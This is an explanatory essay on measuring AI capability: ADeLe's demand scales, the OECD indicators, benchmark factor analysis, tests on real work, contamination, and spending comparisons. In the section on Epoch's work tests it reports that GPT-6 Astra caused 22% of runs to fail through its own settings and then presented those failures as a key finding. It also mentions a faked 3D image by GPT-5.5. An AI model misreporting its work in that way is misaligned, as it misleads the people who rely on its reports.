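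A system's measured ability on these scales still depends on which questions are in the set. A level-3 science question counts towards science knowledge whether it also demands level-3 logic or no logic at all. If most of the questions also demand level-3 logic, a system that is bad at logic will seem to know less science than it does.

Ability scores above 5 also need caution, because the rubrics stop at 5+ and few questions are that hard. The researchers get these scores by extending the curve and assuming that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20. This assumption has half the total weight in the fit.

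### Comparing a task with a system

In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for the marble. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* suggests that the test might demand level 4 in mind modelling and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. The table below compares the test with an invented system on four scales. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column assumes the logistic curve with a slope of 1, as in the Rasch model.

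| Scale | System's ability | Task's demand | Difference | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Mind modelling | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Natural science | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The profiles predict that the system will fail, because it is two levels short in mind modelling and its good comprehension is unlikely to make up for that. Comparing only the averages, 2.25 for the system's abilities and 1.25 for the demands, would give it a 73% chance of success. The profiles also suggest that raising its mind modelling from 2 to 5 would lift the chance of meeting that demand to 73%, while teaching it more science would make no difference.

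To make the comparison with all 18 scales, the researchers train a separate small statistical program for each system. The program learns from the demands of questions the system has already tried and whether the system got them right. It then estimates the system's chance of success on other questions.

### What tests of reasoning demand

One common fault the demand profiles exposed is that some benchmarks test abilities they aren't meant to test. A set of civil service exam questions, for example, is meant to measure logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on nearly all the other scales. LiveBench's reasoning section has the same problem. A system could therefore do badly on either because it lacks knowledge, even if it reasons well.

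Other benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty. For example, TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, which test reasoning about time, can't show how a system's performance changes as such problems get harder.

These differences help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an announcement of the results, says that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. Researchers could cite either result to argue about whether the model reasons, but we would expect both from a model whose ability lies between the levels the two tests demand. People who use "reasoning" to mean a particular kind of thought process could still disagree about whether the model does it.

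The researchers also drew up ability profiles for 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to work through problems at length were better at logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected. They were also better at picking out relevant information and at mind modelling, though the mind-modelling result is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it. In both the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

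### How well the levels predict success

The researchers compared their predictions with those of a language model they had trained to predict success from a question's text and a method that used only an average of numerical codes for the question's words.

The table shows how well each method separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. A figure of 0.8 means that in 80% of pairs with one question of each kind, the method would give the model a better chance on the question it got right. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

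| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word codes | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the trained language model, but they needed far less computing once GPT-4o had rated the questions. Training the predictor took about four seconds per system on a laptop chip, while the language model took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels were more accurate than the language model when the researchers held back whole tasks or benchmarks from the training. Their probabilities were also more realistic, off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the language model.

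A system's average score on a benchmark is no use for this purpose, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The closest figures in the preprint, 0.88 and 0.87, measure how well the method separates successes from failures on familiar tasks, which is different from the share of its predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the same measure was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama.

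GPT-4o, which had also rated the questions, was the most predictable of the 15 models. Llama-3.1-405B was almost as predictable, although it had no part in the rating. If the ratings mainly captured what is hard for GPT-4o, they should have worked much less well for other models.

The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71. The researchers attribute the drop to having too few very hard questions and to missing some combinations of demands. Because o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly, we should expect predictions for today's much stronger reasoning models to be even worse until someone adds harder questions.

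The researchers also found that six of the 19 figures predicted success almost as well as all 19, so the main reason to keep the other 13 is to explain failures.

### Whether this is the missing baseline

ADeLe's designers wanted its scales to share an absolute baseline, with a common zero and unit, so that a level would represent the same amount of demand in chemistry as in mind modelling. The unit is based on how rare it is for a person to succeed. For example, a question belongs at level 3 if a group of 1,000 people would nearly always include someone who could answer it, which works out at roughly one person in 100. Each further level makes success ten times rarer.

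The designers got the idea from the knowledge scales, whose levels run roughly from primary school to graduate study. Education statistics suggested that about a tenth as many people could answer the questions at each level as at the level below. The designers extended this ratio to the other scales as a rule of thumb, without testing thousands of people on each question.

One of the paper's own examples shows how unreliable the rule can be. It puts the Sally-Anne test at level 4, where only about one person in 1,000 should succeed, but most children pass the test by about the age of five. Either the test belongs at a much lower level, or levels in mind modelling don't mean the same thing as levels in chemistry.

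The designers also want the levels to form a ratio scale, so that level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By their rule, about one person in 100,000 succeeds at level 6 and one in 100 at level 3. Those success rates don't show that a level 6 task is twice as demanding as a level 3 task, so the ratios depend on how the designers chose to number the levels.

The rubrics are a convention, like the metre. Anyone can apply them to a new written question before any system has tried it, and the levels don't change when a better model comes out. This is an advance on human-normalised scores, which need a new group of human players for every game. But the scales still use people as the reference, so even if equally few people can do two level-4 tasks, one might be much harder for a machine.

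### The OECD's levels in words

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, are also scales of ability, but they describe each level in a paragraph that a policymaker can read. The nine scales have five levels each, and the top level is meant to represent full human ability. The indicators took five years to develop. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical report behind them and another 25 reviewed it.

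On the language scale, for instance, a level-1 system matches keywords, as a basic web search does. A level-3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings. A level-5 system handles style, tone and humour, and can learn any language from a small amount of data. The OECD assigned these levels on seven of the scales:

| Scale | Level of leading AI systems | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
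| Language | About 3 | Benchmarks for half of roughly 40 kinds of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of example systems, such as ChatGPT 4o |
| Problem solving | 2 for specialised planning programs; language models reach 3 for understanding everyday wording but about 1 for the problems they can handle | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | Up to 3 | Example systems |
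| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 to 3 | Three benchmarks, with each question rated for its demands |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications, plus judgements of 32 component skills |

A different team wrote each scale, and nothing ensures that a 3 in vision is equivalent to a 3 in language. Even the standard for level 5, the top level, varies. In vision it means seeing as well as people do, while in creativity it means matching world-class creators, for example by writing an international bestseller. Ordinary human creativity is only level 4. An average of the nine levels would therefore mean very little.

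The metacognition scale is the closest to ADeLe. Two of ADeLe's designers, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang-Chen, wrote it and based its levels on task demands.

The OECD measures AI against human abilities because they change little over time, so the scales should stay useful until AI surpasses the full human range. The levels assigned to AI go out of date much faster. Those in the table date from the era of GPT-4 and ChatGPT 4o. *From PISA to AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, acknowledged that the levels needed to catch up with the systems of 2025 and promised an update in early 2026. A rating of about 1 for the problems that language models can handle is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture.

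*The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) has since compared the indicators with the needs of different jobs, which is the same idea as comparing a demand profile with an ability profile. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the total gap between what the job requires and what AI can do was smallest for office and administrative work, and larger for jobs that rely on judgement and social interaction. Any such total again depends on the chosen weights.

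### Human categories, new rubrics and the need for a ranking

Both sets of scales, like the ten domains in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, borrow categories from the study of human minds, and these may not suit machines. ADeLe's designers also drew on research into animals and AI, and they left out categories that they thought revealed little about machines. Two of the omitted categories, working memory and processing speed, supply a fifth of the points in the AGI definition. The designers defend using categories that make sense to people by arguing that an explanation is only useful if people can understand it.

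Some of the scales also overlap. For example, questions that demand a lot of abstraction nearly always demand a lot of critical thinking too. The designers argue that two scales are distinct if a question could be high on one and low on the other. That is a fair test of whether the ideas differ, but an evaluator needs many such questions to measure the two abilities separately.

Rating tasks is less laborious now that a language model can do it, and each task needs rating only once for all future systems. The designers also offer a shorter set of questions that gives nearly the same profiles, and *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose small test sets from other benchmarks. People still have to write new rubrics. The current ones cover only text, and the designers propose a second rubric for each scale to divide level 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. *Recent progress on the science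 of evaluations*, by one of the paper's co-authors, anticipates scales for propensities, which are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

The hardest objection to answer is that many people need a ranking, and scores on 18 abilities don't provide one when each system is better at something. Averaging the scores would require choosing weights. The designers suggest using the predictions to choose a system for each task. A law firm could extend this by rating the demands of 200 of its past requests, predicting each system's chance of success on every one, and ranking the systems by how many they are expected to complete, so the weights would come from the firm's own work.

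Such a ranking would be only as accurate as the predictions, which are least reliable for unfamiliar work and reasoning models. It also wouldn't help a regulator who needs one threshold for every use of a system, because there is no equivalent list of requests to start from.

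## Checking the result against work it was not built from

People use an overall score to guess how systems will do on work that wasn't in the benchmarks. The guess can go wrong because systems differ in more ways than one number can capture, because the benchmarks have little to do with the work, or because some systems were tested under better conditions than others. An evaluator can check for all three problems.

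### Whether one number is enough

Suppose 100 systems have each taken 20 benchmarks. If the systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, a single number per system is enough to guess most of the scores. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Principal component analysis is a related method that doesn't assume anything is hidden. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between systems, then another, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains.

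If all *n* benchmarks had the same spread of scores and the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component would capture this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *n*

For 20 benchmarks, the share is 5% if they are unrelated, about 53% if every correlation is 0.5, and 100% if every correlation is 1.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the data behind its index. The first component captured about half the variation between models. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a general capability score. The index equation explained 86% of the variation in scores, but that figure includes differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which principal component analysis normally removes first.

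Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks pair by pair and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which also suggests a strong common factor. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

These correlations partly reflect the choice of models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because much newer models do better on almost any task. An evaluator who wants to tell this year's leading models apart should repeat the analysis on recent models only.

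The second component in Epoch's analysis was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at long office tasks and at operating a computer but worse at video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Claude and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI had to fill many gaps in the data by copying from the five most similar models, which probably made the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. Epoch also acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own domain.

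### Why the common factor need not be the human one

For more than a century, psychologists have argued about what a common factor means. Dhar and colleagues trace the dispute back to Charles Spearman and Godfrey Thomson. Spearman thought that people's scores on different mental tests were correlated because one general ability affected them all. Thomson showed that many small, independent abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 abilities and each test draws on 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 36, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6, even though there is no general ability.

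Epoch AI makes a similar distinction for AI models. In a world it calls "deep", a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and other agentic tasks and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for it, though such training might still improve other skills. A better test would be whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the common factor, but outsiders can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was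 trained on.

In a contingent world, the score predicts success only on the kinds of work that developers had a reason to train for.

Adding people to the data makes a single scale much harder to defend. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and score close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ability score can explain both patterns. A 2026 rebuild of Epoch's index therefore uses four ability scores for each model and group of people, roughly corresponding to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests.

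By late August 2026, the best models were above every human group on the science scale and roughly matched skilled generalists on practical tasks, but experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The science result reflects recall of facts from across a field more than the ability to do research. On one set of chemistry questions, human experts averaged 43% and the best model scored 81%.

The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-ability version, but that doesn't mean four is the right number. The researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the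 ten runs placed the human groups differently.

A single score is a reasonable summary for comparing AI models with one another, provided the evaluator also publishes separate scores for subjects where the leading models differ. It is a poor way to compare AI with people.

### Whether the score predicts other work

There is some evidence that combining benchmarks helps. Ho and colleagues found that their index tracked METR's time horizons more closely than the median single benchmark, which explained 62% of the variation. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but none of those shared more than 13 models with METR's data, so that may have been luck.

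METR's tasks are mostly software problems, though, and so are many of the benchmarks in the index. Results on tasks less similar to the benchmarks can be quite different. Dhar and colleagues compared ARC-AGI scores with Arena ratings and found that the models that were better at the puzzles weren't necessarily the ones people preferred.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job over to AI agents, but they failed every task. Epoch then built a larger test. In the October round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee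 would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

Epoch graded the work against the standard it expects of employees. The score is the percentage of rubric items the work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues consider a task that scores 65% a failure. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all work at that level if an employee had submitted it. A model may also get the easier items right and miss the ones that matter. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

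In November Epoch ran the test on newer models, including the two at the top of its index. Hong found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task, but the leaders were no longer level:

| Round | Model | Epoch's index | Average on Epoch's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 65% |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 65% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | roughly 174 | 65% |
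| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

Judging by their index, the November models should have been about equally useful to Epoch, but they differed by 17 points. The difference is in the direction Claudiness would suggest, since most of these tasks involve long stretches of office work, although Epoch found that component in much older models.

Epoch graded the November work by hand. This is slow, but a model would have been a poor substitute because the models rated their own output above better work by people. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had a similar problem with freelance projects. Its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D image by GPT-5.5. A judge could expose it only by opening the project file and inspecting the shapes, so an AI judge that can't reliably operate the software would miss it.

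The main limit of Epoch's test is its size. With 11 tasks, as in October, the margin of error depends heavily on how much the gap between two models varies from task to task. If it typically varies by 20 points, an average lead of 17 points has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. If it varies by 30, the margin is about 20 points, and the lead could be luck. All the work also comes from a single research organisation.

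Comparing the rounds is also risky, because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful, but it lowers the average score, which therefore doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI could take over.

Other tests of real work put the leaders in a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, although it did badly at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter less there. The result doesn't contradict Epoch's, because a research organisation and a chip designer need different things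 done.

Two earlier models with almost the same index performed very differently on a test of research ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, with an index of 162, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5, with 162.5, achieved 2%. This was a single problem, so it shows that models with nearly equal indexes can differ greatly on a research task, but not which model is generally better at research.

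The index is still useful. It puts the leading closed models ahead, and in Epoch's October test those models also did best on well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with these. When all the systems in a comparison are close to the top, their scores barely differ and other factors decide the order. An evaluator should therefore set some work aside before building the score, then test weak systems as well as the leaders on that work.

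### Whether some systems had seen the questions

A system that saw the test questions in training can score well by remembering the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems it had helped create. OpenAI said that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the automatic tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

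Suppose a system has seen 20% of the problems and gets all of those right, but would solve only 60% of problems that are new to it. It would score 68%, ahead of a slightly better system that had seen none of them and scored 65%. Faulty tests add to the advantage of having seen the problems. If a test accepts only one version of a correct fix, a system that remembers that version passes, while one that works out a different correct fix fails.

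An evaluator can check whether a system is relying on what it has read about a task by giving it a newer version of that task. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a strategy card game that came out nearly a decade ago, and its 2026 sequel. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. These rates aren't directly comparable because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games on the original and 95% on the sequel. On a scale from 0 for no wins to 1 for the top players' win rate, Astra scores 0.20 on the original and 0.37 on the sequel. Its results on the original therefore don't seem to come only from what it had read about the game.

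### Whether effort, tools and spending were equal

Epoch AI says it still has to make benchmark scores comparable on equal terms. One difficulty is that users can set many models to reason for longer before answering. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports Artificial Analysis's figures for Claude Fable 5.2. The model led the firm's index with a score of 65, but it produced 275 million tokens (words or pieces of words), almost four times the median for competing systems. Each task took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54.

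Many evaluators take each model's best result. Epoch's study of Claudiness used the best result across reasoning settings, and Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists each model at its best effort level. This suits a buyer who would use the best setting, but it favours models with more settings, just as picking the best of many private versions inflates a rating on the Arena.

Reporting the time taken makes such results easier to judge. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so Astra's higher score didn't come from working longer.

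The software around a model can affect its score even more than its effort setting does, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The model's score rose to 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. MindStudio, a software company, argues that this may well be fair, because products such as ChatGPT might do the same. But it objects that OpenAI's launch chart showed the 99.9% beside older models' results from less favourable conditions.

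The Center for AI Safety's freelance projects have a milder version of the same problem. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them acceptably, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. But the Center now runs each model in the strongest widely available software for its family, and that software has improved, so newer models also had better tools. This is sensible for measuring what customers can get, but to measure how much the models themselves improved, the evaluator would have to run an old model with the new software.

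Differences in spending can be invisible in a table of scores. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with three runs of each:

| Model | Runs solved, out of 63 | Total cost | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |

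The first two models tie on accuracy, but one costs 60% more. Companies have begun to advertise such differences. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

No single budget is fair to every system. A fixed limit per task penalises a system that would succeed with more time, while unlimited spending favours whoever is willing to pay. Where possible, the evaluator should run each system at several budgets and plot its score against the budget.

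### What to publish with an overall score

Outsiders can't make any of these checks without knowing how the evaluator got the result. Epoch recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

The table shows what an evaluator should publish, using the invented systems X, Y and Z. The interval and the costs are also invented.

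| What to state | Entry for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|
| Tasks and weights | Exam, mathematics and game, one third each |
| Lower and upper references | Exam 25 and 85; mathematics 0 and 10; game 200 and 7,200 (chance or random play, and a practised human) |
| Method of combination | Geometric mean, chosen before the tests |
| Result | X 1.00, Y 0.98, Z 0.79 |
| Uncertainty | X's score is 1.02 times Y's, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.16 |
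| Spending per task | X $12, Y $90, Z $10 |
| Other reasonable choices | X is first or joint first on six of seven averages; Y leads on the arithmetic mean, or if mathematics counts for more than 34% |

The references need a note on who the practised human was and how the evaluator tested them. The spending needs a note on effort settings, tools, the number of attempts and any exceptions. For example, Epoch AI states that it uses the same setting for condensing earlier play for every model in its board-game benchmark except the Fable series. Zapier names a version of Fable 5.1 that it left out because that version had a second model as backup.

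The last row of the table is the most likely to change a reader's mind. In September 2026, many comparisons reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had beaten GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 on an independent index. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) points out that these scores came from an outdated version of the index, and that the models tied at 53 on the current version.

X's lead over Y is no more reliable. Raising the weight of mathematics from 33.3% to just over 34% reverses it, and the interval includes values that put Y ahead. The evaluator should report X and Y as tied, and publish all the task scores so that readers with different needs can apply their own weights.
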